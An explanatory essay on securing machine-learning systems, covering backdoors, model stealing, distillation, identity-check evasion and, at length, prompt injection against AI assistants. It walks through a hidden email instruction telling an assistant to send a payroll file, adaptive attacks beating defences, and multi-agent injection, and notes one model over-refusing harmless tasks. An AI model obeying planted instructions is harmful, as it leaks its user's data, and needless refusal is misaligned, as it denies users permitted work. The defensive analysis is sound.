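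Most companies cannot inspect this data, because they use a model that somebody else trained. They can still limit what the model can do. The backdoored agent has to run a command to do harm, whatever the trigger, so Hu and colleagues recommend restricting which commands an agent may run and asking a person to confirm the risky ones.

### Reviewing what a model has learnt

Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages, after 16 hours, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025). Signatures could not have helped, because the users really had written the messages Tay learned from. Tay was vulnerable because whatever users taught it could appear in its public posts without anyone checking it first.

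Microsoft could have collected each day's conversations, removed the abusive ones, and trained a new version in private. Staff could then have run that version through a fixed set of test conversations before releasing it, and kept the old version to restore if they had missed something. The chatbot would have learned a day late, and Microsoft would have had to pay reviewers, but both drawbacks seem minor for a chatbot that represents a large company.

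Review works well against this sort of poisoning because the damage is easy to see, but it is poor at catching a backdoor, which stays hidden unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

### Model files and software packages

An attacker may not need to poison data if a company will install the attacker's software. Some model file formats can contain program code that runs when someone opens the file. Developers also build on free software packages that other people maintain. In 2026, a North Korean group reportedly put malicious code into one such package, the Axios library, in an attack that had nothing to do with how any model behaves.

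The defences are the same as for other software. A company can record the exact version and hash of every package it has approved, so that nobody can substitute another. It can open unfamiliar model files on an isolated machine, and prefer formats that store only numbers. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. If attackers have taken over the publisher's account, their version will have a valid hash. Waiting a few days before installing new releases gives others time to discover such tampering, but it delays urgent security fixes.

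A format that stores only numbers keeps out hidden programs but not backdoors, which are part of the model's parameters. To protect against backdoors, the company has to rely on the reputation of whoever trained the model and on limiting the model's permissions.

### Stealing parameters through an interface

Companies that sell access to a model have four main controls against copying: rate limits, account verification, usage monitoring and restricted outputs. They can monitor usage for queries that look like an attempt to collect training data, such as thousands of prompts that systematically cover one skill. They can also restrict outputs to what customers need, such as an answer without the model's internal scores.

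The value of restricted outputs became clear when Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models for under $20. A language model chooses its next token, a word or piece of a word, by giving every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer computes these scores as

s = W·g,

where g is a list of h internal numbers, W is the layer's table of parameters, and s is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than h. As a small example, suppose a model scores five words using only two internal numbers. Every list of five scores is then a mixture of the same two patterns, so after two different lists, any further list is a combination of those two. An attacker who notices this has learned that h is 2. With enough lists, the attacker can also work out W, apart from a mathematical transformation that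 the scores do not reveal.

OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the score of any token. The researchers gave four tokens at a time a large enough bonus to lift them into the top five, read off their values and subtracted the bonus. They repeated this across the vocabulary to recover the scores for every token.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports that the hidden dimension, the width of a model's internal layers, was 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers also measured the hidden dimension of two versions of GPT-3.5, and estimated that stealing the last layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

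The simplest countermeasure is to forbid customers from using bonuses and viewing probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Removing bonuses altogether would hinder the attack further, but honest customers use them to steer what a model writes. Developers could instead split the model's last layer in two, which would make the model less efficient to run. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them.

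In this case, restricting the interface was a better defence than redesigning the model. But the stakes were low, since Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

### Copying abilities through ordinary use

A rival can copy a model's abilities without access to its parameters by training another model on its answers. This technique is called distillation, and many companies use it legitimately on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

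Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model this way makes sense. They argue that the thief could build one instead, and that a copy is never better than the original. In their example, a thief copying a translation service with more than 100 languages would have to copy over 5,000 language pairs. They also point out that volunteers reproduced much of an early GPT model within about a year of OpenAI licensing it to Microsoft.

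In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published that February, the company accused three Chinese AI developers of copying its Claude models on a large scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives the number for each company:

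| Company | Exchanges | What they concentrated on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, coordinating tools |

The figures are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

If the accusation is right, these companies were already training their own models and copied only the skills they found hardest or most expensive to develop. Even at 10 cents an exchange, 16 million exchanges would cost $1.6 million, a small sum for a leading AI developer. A thief can likewise copy only the language pairs that sell from a translation service. Even if the copy never overtakes the original, a slightly worse model at a lower price can still take customers away.

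The campaigns also showed the limits of each control. Anthropic does not allow people to use its services in China (The Hacker News, 2026), so its account checks should have kept these customers out, but they got in through commercial proxy services, which pass on other people's requests. Rate limits would have made little difference, because 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, and many honest programmers use Claude more than that. Restricting outputs would not have stopped the copying, because the copiers wanted the answers that every customer pays for.

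Anthropic's monitoring found the campaigns, but only after the accounts had collected millions of answers. Anthropic responded by building programs to recognise such traffic, strengthening its account checks and sharing information with other developers. It is also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these measures work, because a company can count only the copying it detects.

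Stricter monitoring also affects honest customers. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones used to copy its model, and its monitoring flags 90% of the fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. If the service closed every flagged account automatically, nearly a third of the closed accounts would belong to honest customers.

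### What differential privacy guarantees

Inversion exposes the people in the training data, and the best-known defence is differential privacy. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record hardly changes what anyone can learn from the result. Formally, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a random procedure that trains a model or answers a query. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

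P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S].

Here ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means a stronger guarantee. This ε is unrelated to the one that limits an evasion attack.

An old survey method meets this definition. A clinic asks its patients whether they have a certain illness, and each patient secretly flips a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A patient with the illness answers "yes" 75% of the time and a patient without it 25% of the time, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. If a neighbour thought a particular patient had a 10% chance of being ill, learning that the patient answered "yes" would raise that to 25%.

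The clinic can still estimate how common the illness is, because it knows how much randomness the coins add, but the estimate is less precise. If 10% of patients are ill, the clinic has to survey roughly nine times as many people to match the precision of truthful answers.

Developers can apply differential privacy to a model in two ways. The first is to limit how much any one record affects the parameters during training and to add random noise. This changes the model, as adversarial training does, and usually makes it less accurate, but it also protects people in the data if someone steals the parameters. The second is to leave the model unchanged and add noise to its answers, which is closer to a conventional control. Differential privacy therefore does not belong wholly to either of the two approaches to defence.

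Raff and colleagues prefer differential privacy, which adds noise to a model's answers, to a robust model because it is easy to add to an interface and its protection is provable. They note that Google, Microsoft, LinkedIn and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully. But the protection weakens with every answer. If each answer has an ε of 0.1, the combined ε for 100 answers can be as high as 10, which allows the probability of getting the same answers with and without one person's record in the training data to differ by a factor of about 22,000. The noise therefore works only if the operator caps each person's queries.

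Accuracy tends to fall most for unusual cases. If only one patient in the data has a rare disease, the noise has to hide that patient, so the model can learn very little about the disease. Raff and colleagues suggest combining rare categories into an "other" category, which makes people easier to hide but the model less useful.

Differential privacy is a weak defence against distillation, because it hides individual records but preserves the general patterns that a rival wants to copy. Raff and colleagues say only that it can slow such theft. Their "solvable" rating therefore fits model inversion better than model extraction.

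### When the data itself leaks

Adding noise to a model does not protect a dataset that anyone can download. When the face recognition company left its training data and code on a misconfigured server, attackers could have downloaded the photographs without using model inversion. Requiring a login for the server would have prevented the leak, and a routine scan for publicly accessible storage could have found the mistake.

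Raff and colleagues recommend two further precautions for such a company. It could keep its original data on a machine with no network connection and train on a working copy that contains hidden marks. If someone stole the working copy and built a product with it, the marks might help the company prove where the data came from. The service could also answer face searches with only "match" or "no match", which gives an attacker less information than a detailed score. Once someone had downloaded the photographs, neither precaution would protect the people in them.

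## Evasion of fraud, malware and identity checks

Criminals can pass identity checks by using stolen photographs of the people they are impersonating. A more robust face recognition model may not help, because the photographs do show those people. In this case and the others below, the practical question is which control would have stopped the attack at the lowest cost.

### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

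In a case that Shanghai prosecutors made public in 2021, a gang registered shell companies on a government platform and used them to issue fake tax invoices. The platform checked the face of each person who registered. Lan (2021), in *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业*, a report for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, describes how the gang passed the check:

1. They bought a stranger's high-resolution photograph and identity details for 30 yuan.
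2. They animated the photograph with a phone app, so that the face nodded, blinked and opened its mouth.
3. They took the face check on a modified phone, which kept its camera off and supplied the prepared video instead.

The suspects charged other customers 25 to 300 yuan to get past a check. At the top price, a false identity cost about 330 yuan, or $50.

Raff and colleagues say the criminals obtained $77 million. MITRE (2023), whose list of attacks was their source for the case, also describes losses of that size. But the prosecutors' figure, just over 500 million yuan, was the total face value of the fake invoices. Businesses buy such invoices to claim expenses they never had, so the state loses only part of that sum in tax, and the sellers earn a fee. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the gang made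 millions of yuan.

Raff and colleagues suggest replacing the face check with fingerprints or, better, having people register in person and giving them a cryptographic key to prove their identity from then on. The key would stop an attacker with an animated photograph, unless the attacker could use the photograph to obtain the key. The gang also beat the face check in an app that manages electronic business licences, then added a clerk who could use the licences. If owners could replace a lost key through a similar app, the gang could have got the key too.

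In-person registration also fails against people who lend their own identity. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2021), a Chinese legal newspaper, describes an unemployed man whose acquaintance offered to pay for his travel and meals if he would "show his face" and sign some papers. He became the legal head of a trading company whose bank account received money from a romance scam. A visit to a government office would not have exposed him, because he was using his real identity. But a front man costs more than a photograph, and he can tell the police who recruited him. In this case, the police found him and another front man, who soon led them to the organiser.

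An office visit burdens every honest founder, especially those who live far away or have trouble travelling. That may be acceptable once in the life of a company, but hardly for every new shopping account. Security specialists whom Lan interviewed recommend instead that platforms refuse software that imitates a phone, and that phone makers build in a security module that stops anyone from bypassing the camera. These measures would have blocked the gang's method without an office visit, so they were probably the least burdensome remedy, at least until the gang found another way to fake a face.

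Better identity checks would not stop all invoice fraud. Chen (2023), in *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking*, reports a case about 200 times as large, involving over 100 billion yuan. The gang controlled a real company and hacked into a system to inflate the company's recorded oil stocks.

### Deepfakes and replaced camera feeds

The same trick still worked in 2025, with better tools. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a test by iProov, which sells identity checks. iProov staff passed a mobile identity check under a false name using widely available face-swap software and a virtual camera, a program that feeds video to an app as if it came from the phone's own camera.

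Many identity checks require particular movements as evidence that a live person is present. Modern deepfakes can reproduce those movements convincingly, and SecurityBrief US adds that a virtual camera also removes protections that rely on trusted hardware. iProov's chief scientist describes an "explosion" in attack methods over the previous year. The company profits from fear of these attacks, and a test in its own environment cannot measure how many criminals succeed.

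Some people fool facial recognition without deepfakes. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) reports that local government staff in Wenzhou wore printed masks of absent colleagues to clock in for them. Securing the camera would not have prevented this, because the staff wore the masks in front of the real camera, but a supervisor standing near the clock could have stopped it.

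*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) observes that earlier research focused on whether face recognition models withstand adversarial attacks and neglected the rest of the checking procedure, which is the part the tax fraud exploited.

Attackers can also compute inputs that fool the face-recognition model itself. Lan reports that researchers at RealAI, a company with roots at Tsinghua University, used one photograph of a person to make a pair of glasses that unlocked 19 models of phone in 15 minutes. However, one of RealAI's product managers said that criminals were mainly attacking the liveness checks. A more robust model might well resist the glasses, but a bank that also asks for a key would stop both the glasses and the attacks on liveness checks.

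### A spam filter and a voice check

Proofpoint's spam filter could record its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. An attacker could get these scores by writing to addresses that did not exist and reading the headers in the "undeliverable" replies. Researchers found that they could train a copy of the model on the scores and use the copy to write emails that the original would score favourably.

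Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) recommends a setting that rejects mail to nonexistent addresses before another server can send such a reply. Customers can also remove the headers, which some use to see how the filter scored a message. Either change takes little effort and withholds the information needed to build the copy.

Proofpoint says it changed its spam rules every five minutes and that the vast majority of its customers also ran a second spam engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. A copy of the first engine would therefore be of limited use and soon out of date. Proofpoint rated the weakness 3.7 out of 10, but customers who relied on the first engine alone faced more risk than that score suggests.

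Voice checks often have several layers as well. A banking app may ask the caller to read out random numbers, then test whether the voice is a recording, whether the words are right and whether the speaker is the customer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) targeted the last test in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*. They computed a sound that, when played from a laptop while the attacker spoke, made the model mistake the attacker for the customer whatever the words were.

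The attack fooled the speaker model every time, and speech recognition software could still make out most of the words. But only 67.7% of the recordings passed the test meant to detect replayed audio. With three independent attempts, an attacker would have a 97% chance of passing that test at least once.

The researchers also had advantages that a criminal might lack. They knew everything about the speaker model, measured the echo of the meeting room in advance, and placed the microphone 1.7 metres from the speaker. The study had only three volunteers.

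Raff and colleagues suggest accepting voice checks only from devices the customer has registered, such as a particular phone number. This would stop both the laptop attack and a cloned voice without changing the speaker model. It would cost little, since a bank usually has its customers' numbers already. However, criminals sometimes persuade phone companies to transfer a number to them, so a key stored in the phone is safer. Customers who lose their phones need another way to verify their identity, and the bank has to protect that method as carefully as the first.

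### The Cylance bypass

Cylance had no such control over who used its model, because its antivirus product ran on customers' own computers and anyone could become a customer. In July 2019 two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they had reverse-engineered the product and found that its model treated text from a certain video game as a strong sign that a file was safe. When they appended some of this text to malicious files, the product classified most of the files as harmless.

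SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that two researchers developed and wrote up the bypass in about a week. It worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. The researchers chose Cylance partly because it was easy to download, after finding a rival's product harder to get. That difficulty deterred two people with limited time, but it might not deter a criminal group, which could buy a licence through a front company.

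Rate limits and account checks do not stop an attacker who can test files offline. BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, responded to the bypass of Cylance's malware detector within three days, mostly by changing the model and the data it received (BlackBerry, 2019). It added tamper checks to the program that extracts features from each file, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry disputed that the bypass was "universal" and measured a 50% success rate in its own tests.

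In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official vulnerability notice, the CERT Coordination Center considered the effort low at either rate. It expected the fix to stop the published text from working but doubted it would stop similar tricks, because attackers almost certainly still had enough features to manipulate. It advised customers to scan files at the mail server or network as well, and vendors to keep using traditional signatures and rules. The Skylight researchers also favoured combining machine learning with older methods.

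Conventional controls could help Cylance's customers, but fixing the product's bias towards game text required changing the model.

### Models that ignore reassuring content

Developers can build a detector so that appending harmless content never makes a file look safer. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, do this by forbidding negative weights. In the simplest version, the detector flags a file if

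w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ t, where every w is zero or more.

Each x is 1 if the file has a certain feature and 0 if it does not, each w is the weight of that feature, and t is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the weights are as follows:

| Feature | Ordinary model | Non-negative model |
|---|---|---|
| Records what the user types | +4 | +4 |
| Hides itself from the user | +3 | +3 |
| Contains text from a popular game | −3 | 0 |

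A malicious program with the first two features scores 7, so both models flag it. If its author appends the game text, the ordinary model's score falls to 4 and the program passes. The non-negative model's score stays at 7.

But legitimate programs also lose the benefit of reassuring features. Suppose a parental-control program also records typing and hides itself, and the ordinary model lets it through because it contains its well-known maker's name, which has a weight of −3. The non-negative model can't count the name in the program's favour, so it flags the program. Raising the threshold to 8 would clear both this program and the malicious one.

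A monotonic model's score can only stay the same or rise when someone adds content. Fleshman and colleagues tested their monotonic models against attackers who knew everything about the model but could only add content. Evasion fell to almost zero for malware and exactly zero for spam. However, the loss in detection can be large. One earlier monotonic malware detector caught about 13% less malware than its unprotected counterpart, which its designers regarded as a trade-off for security.

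That price may now be much lower. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that many detectors in effect add up the evidence from all of an app's features, so enough harmless code can outweigh the malicious part. Their own detector, MalSets, works differently:

1. It rates each feature separately on many internal measures.
2. For each measure, it keeps only the highest rating that any feature received.
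3. It combines these highest ratings using no negative weights.

Adding harmless code can't lower the highest rating, so it can't lower the final score. Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on Android apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from mid-2022 to the end of 2024, updating it every month. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. None of the five kinds of attack evaded MalSets, even when the attackers had full knowledge of the model. When nobody was attacking, MalSets performed as well as the best existing detectors.

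This defence offers a much better trade-off than adversarial training does for images, because it fits what the attacker can do. Malware authors can easily add to a program but risk breaking it if they remove anything. Photographs have no such asymmetry, and Fleshman and colleagues found that the defence had only limited benefits for image models.

Even for malware, the guarantee covers only additions. Packing hides suspicious features instead of outweighing them, so both teams exclude it from their claims. For such cases, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes an alternative that uses only features that are hard for an attacker to change. Any type of detector can use this approach, but developers have to find enough such features.

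### When conventional controls are enough

These cases suggest four conditions under which a company can usually rely on conventional controls:

1. The defender controls access to the model. Proofpoint could stop strangers from collecting its scores, but Cylance could not stop customers from studying its product.
2. Attacks require behaviour that honest users don't show. Few honest people write to hundreds of nonexistent addresses, whereas both honest founders and the tax gang submitted a video of a face.
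3. The defender can block a wrong answer before it does harm, or reverse the harm later. A bank can hold a large transfer for a day, but nobody can take back a stolen file.
4. Monitoring leads to action in time. The two people prosecuted for the tax fraud had been operating since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post, so whatever monitoring existed was too slow.

The first condition seems to matter most in practice. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) draws on a security test of machine learning systems at Microsoft and concludes that access control and permissions were still the systems' most important protection.

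The conditions can also compensate for one another. A bank that can reverse every payment, for instance, can tolerate slower monitoring. Four harder cases show what happens when several conditions fail together.

| System | Controls access | Attacks look unusual | Can block or reverse harm | Monitoring acts in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus on customers' computers | No | Sometimes | Partly | Sometimes |
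| Open-weight model | No | Developer cannot tell | No | No |
| Self-driving car | No | Sometimes | Only before a crash | Rarely |
| Open content moderation | Partly | Often not | Partly | Depends on the speed of spread |

An antivirus maker can recover some control by moving part of the analysis to its own servers, where it can limit queries and notice repeated testing. BlackBerry fixed its cloud scoring first and took a few more days to update customers' computers. But offline computers still need protection, so the product still includes a model that attackers can study at leisure.

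An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot limit queries, watch for misuse or recall copies, so all four conditions fail. Making the model robust does not necessarily solve this, because anyone with a copy can retrain it and remove the developer's protections. A company that runs such a model on its own servers can still control access to its own service, although attackers can prepare white-box attacks on their own copies.

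Self-driving cars don't meet the first condition, because anyone can put up a sign or a sticker by the road. They often don't meet the last one either, because the car may have only a second to react. It is therefore worth making recognition more reliable, and also adding independent checks that don't change the recognition model, such as a map of known stop signs or a second type of sensor.

Anyone can post on an open platform, and posting a forbidden image takes the same steps as posting a holiday photograph. The platform can limit new accounts and remove posts later. Removal works well for spam that ten people have seen, but badly for a private photograph that thousands have already copied. Because posters can crop or blur a known image in seconds, a model that still recognises it after such changes could save a great deal of review work.

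### What the controls cost

How much a control inconveniences honest people depends largely on whether it applies to everyone. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 account applications a year, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a branch visit takes each applicant an hour. If everyone has to visit, honest applicants lose 99,900 hours a year.

Now suppose the bank has software that detects replaced camera feeds, catching 90% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. If only flagged applicants have to visit, honest people lose 1,998 hours, about a fiftieth as many, and 10 fraudsters get through unchecked. At 15 minutes a case, staff spend 522 hours a year on the 2,088 flagged applications. Only 90 of those are fraudulent, so more than 95% of the people staff question are honest. Many may have been flagged simply because their phones are old or unusual.

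For the bank, this is the better choice if the 10 missed fraudsters cause less damage than the value of 97,902 hours of honest people's time. At $20 an hour, the break-even point is about $196,000 per fraudster. Few new accounts could cause a loss that large, but a company that can issue tax invoices might, which is a reason to treat new accounts and such companies differently.

Some controls also create new data for criminals to steal. The tax gang could buy faces for 30 yuan because so many organisations had collected them. A lawyer quoted by Lan proposed keeping commercial face data in national or provincial centres, which would reduce the number of copies but make each centre a more valuable target. Fingerprint data, which the other remedy suggested by Raff and colleagues relies on, can also be stolen, and a bank cannot replace a customer's fingerprints as it can a stolen key.

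## Prompt injection: training the model or limiting what it may do

An AI assistant that reads email accepts input from anyone who knows the address, so its owner cannot keep attackers away from the model. The owner can limit what the assistant may do after reading a message, and the developer can train the model to ignore instructions from strangers.

Suppose Maya, who runs a small company, has an AI assistant that reads her incoming mail, can open her private files and can send messages in her name. She tells it to send a customer, Priya, the file requested in Priya's latest email. Priya asks for the draft contract, but her email also includes a forwarded newsletter in which an attacker has hidden a line of white text telling AI assistants to send the payroll file to another address. If Maya's assistant obeys, the attacker learns what her staff earn, even though neither Maya nor Priya was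 careless.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives all its text as a single sequence of tokens. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, Maya's request and Priya's email, and the model predicts what comes next from all of it. Training may have taught the model to treat an email as material to work on rather than as instructions to follow, but nothing guarantees that it will.

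SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such boundary between instructions and data. Developers may therefore never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they did SQL injection.

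The possible damage depends on what the model can do. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The worst result is that the candidate gets an interview they don't deserve. When a model can use tools, David C advises developers to plan for the worst that someone with direct access to those tools could do. In Maya's case, the attacker could open any of her files and send it to anyone.

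Passwords do not help, because the assistant uses Maya's account no matter whose instructions it follows. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions it may take there.

A "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Security engineers can repair most such programs, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends making attacks less likely and less harmful. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

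### Training models and filtering their input

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second, and any in an email, file or web page last. The training examples include planted instructions, and the model learns to carry on with the user's task despite them.

Other defences leave the model unchanged. Some mark the untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. Others, called detectors, are separate models that read each email first and block any that seem to contain an attack.

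Some recent models resist standard attacks well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
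| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |

Flash Lite's low attack rate probably reflects limited ability rather than good training. It completed barely a quarter of ordinary tasks, so it is likely to fail at many of the attacker's tasks too. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the test environment resembled an attack, so it completed fewer than its ability would suggest.

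GPT-5.5 is not immune either. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked on every leading model tested.

Defences tested only against fixed attacks can look much stronger than they are. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

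Marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request had kept the success rate of standard attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. The researchers also held a contest in which over 500 participants got past every defence they faced.

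These results come from well-equipped attackers. Nasr and colleagues had plenty of computing power, and after each attempt on a detector they used its verdict and confidence score to improve the next one. A stranger who emails Maya can't see her detector's verdict or score, but if she uses a popular product, the stranger can get a copy and practise on it, as the researchers who bypassed Cylance's antivirus did.

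The trained models may have failed because their developers trained them against a fixed set of attacks. In image recognition, only adversarial training against freshly computed attacks has given real protection. This is probably harder for language models because automated attacks on them are slow and unreliable. In one part of the study, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

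Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office notices, so a detector strict enough to stop them would also block many genuine messages.

Detectors are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a detector stops 95% of attacks, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that 95% is a failing grade in web security. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attackers.

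### Limiting what the assistant may do

None of the twelve defences removed any of an agent's permissions. David C thinks developers should concentrate on limiting permissions, because such limits do not depend on a model's judgement. He passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, Maya's assistant could not open her files while handling Priya's email, because Priya has no right to open them. This would protect the payroll file, but the assistant could no longer send Priya the contract.

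Willison proposes a looser rule, that an agent should never combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to make an agent with all three send out the private data, but removing any one of them prevents this theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is similar, but its third property also covers changing things, such as deleting files. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any one session until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or some other reliable check.

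Maya's assistant has all three. Meta works through the options for an email assistant much like hers:

| What Maya restricts | What she gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail, to senders she trusts | Help with mail from new customers | The newsletter that Priya forwarded still gets in |
| Private data, by closing off her files and old mail | Sending files, and replies that draw on earlier messages | The assistant may send spam in her name |
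| Outgoing messages, to trusted addresses or those she approves | Some of her time, and automatic replies to new contacts | She may approve an attack out of habit |

A user can change the assistant's restrictions during the day. She could let it read strangers' mail without access to her files and then, before it opens the files, remove its ability to send anything.

The limit on outgoing messages has to cover more than email. If the assistant can load a picture from the web, an attacker can have it put stolen data into the picture's address, and the attacker's server receives the data when the assistant requests the picture. Willison considers the possible ways to send data out almost limitless. People who connect their own tools for mail, files and browsing may create one without noticing, and the makers of the individual tools cannot prevent it.

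Human approval works only if the person reads the requests. Suppose the assistant sends 40 messages a day and asks Maya to approve each one. Over 250 working days, she gets 10,000 requests. If five of them are attacks, she has to spot one attack in every 2,000 requests.

If the assistant asks for her approval only before writing to a new address, and 5% of its messages go to new addresses, she gets about 500 requests a year. If all five attacks use new addresses, one request in 100 is an attack, and she is more likely to notice it. But she would no longer see a request if an attacker got the assistant to send the payroll file to one of her existing customers.

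### How CaMeL handles Maya's request

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues, a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind, published CaMeL, a design in which the agent commits to a plan before any model reads untrusted text. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison, who explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). For Maya's request, a planning model that sees her words but not the email would write a short program like this:

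```
email   = latest_email(sender = "Priya")
name    = extract(email, "the file she asks for")
address = extract(email, "her email address")
send(open_file(name), to = address)
```

The rest happens in four steps:

1. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches Priya's email. The planning model never sees it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the file name and the address.
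3. The software labels both answers as coming from an email, and so as untrusted.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks a policy. Maya's might say that a file can go only to people who are allowed to read it, and that she has to approve any exception.

The hidden line cannot make the assistant send a second message, because the program has only one step that sends anything. The attacker can still try to corrupt the second model's two answers. If the model returns the attacker's address instead of Priya's, the software asks Maya, because the attacker is not on the list of people allowed to read the contract. If it returns the name of the payroll file, the software also stops, because Priya may not read that file. But if it returns the name of an old draft of the contract that Priya is allowed to read, the policy permits the message and she gets the wrong draft.

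Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks on the five models they tested from 12.9% to 0.2%. They used no policies, so the improvement came from fixing the plan in advance. Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, co-wrote the study.

CaMeL also leaves more work unfinished. On 112 tasks in industrial equipment management, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. If Maya's assistant lost 13.4 points, she would have to do about one more job in seven herself. For GPT-5.5, which had resisted all 949 attacks without help, the benchmarks show only the drop in completed tasks. The benefit is protection against attacks that the benchmark does not include.

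The attacks that still worked all passed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked a team of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records from a database, which also contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as instructions from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though all three agents were running CaMeL.

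Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, much as parameterised queries keep commands and data separate in databases. None of the attacks then succeeded, but the completion rate fell by another 3.2 points on average.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to plan before it saw the data. If Priya writes that she wants the file she mentioned last week, an ordinary assistant looks up last week's email. With CaMeL, the assistant can do that only if the original plan included that step. Stronger models lost fewer tasks, perhaps because they plan for more possibilities.

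Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the case where the untrusted text itself contains the steps, as it would if Maya asked the assistant to follow the instructions in her landlord's email. *Learning to Inject* (2026) argues more generally that fixed plans give up the flexibility that makes agents useful.

CaMeL can also do much worse when attackers plant false data instead of instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports these success rates:

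| Version of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Not used | 49.1% |
| Fixed plan, no policies | 25.0% |
| Policies added | 23.1% |
| Policies added, and indirect influence tracked | 0% |

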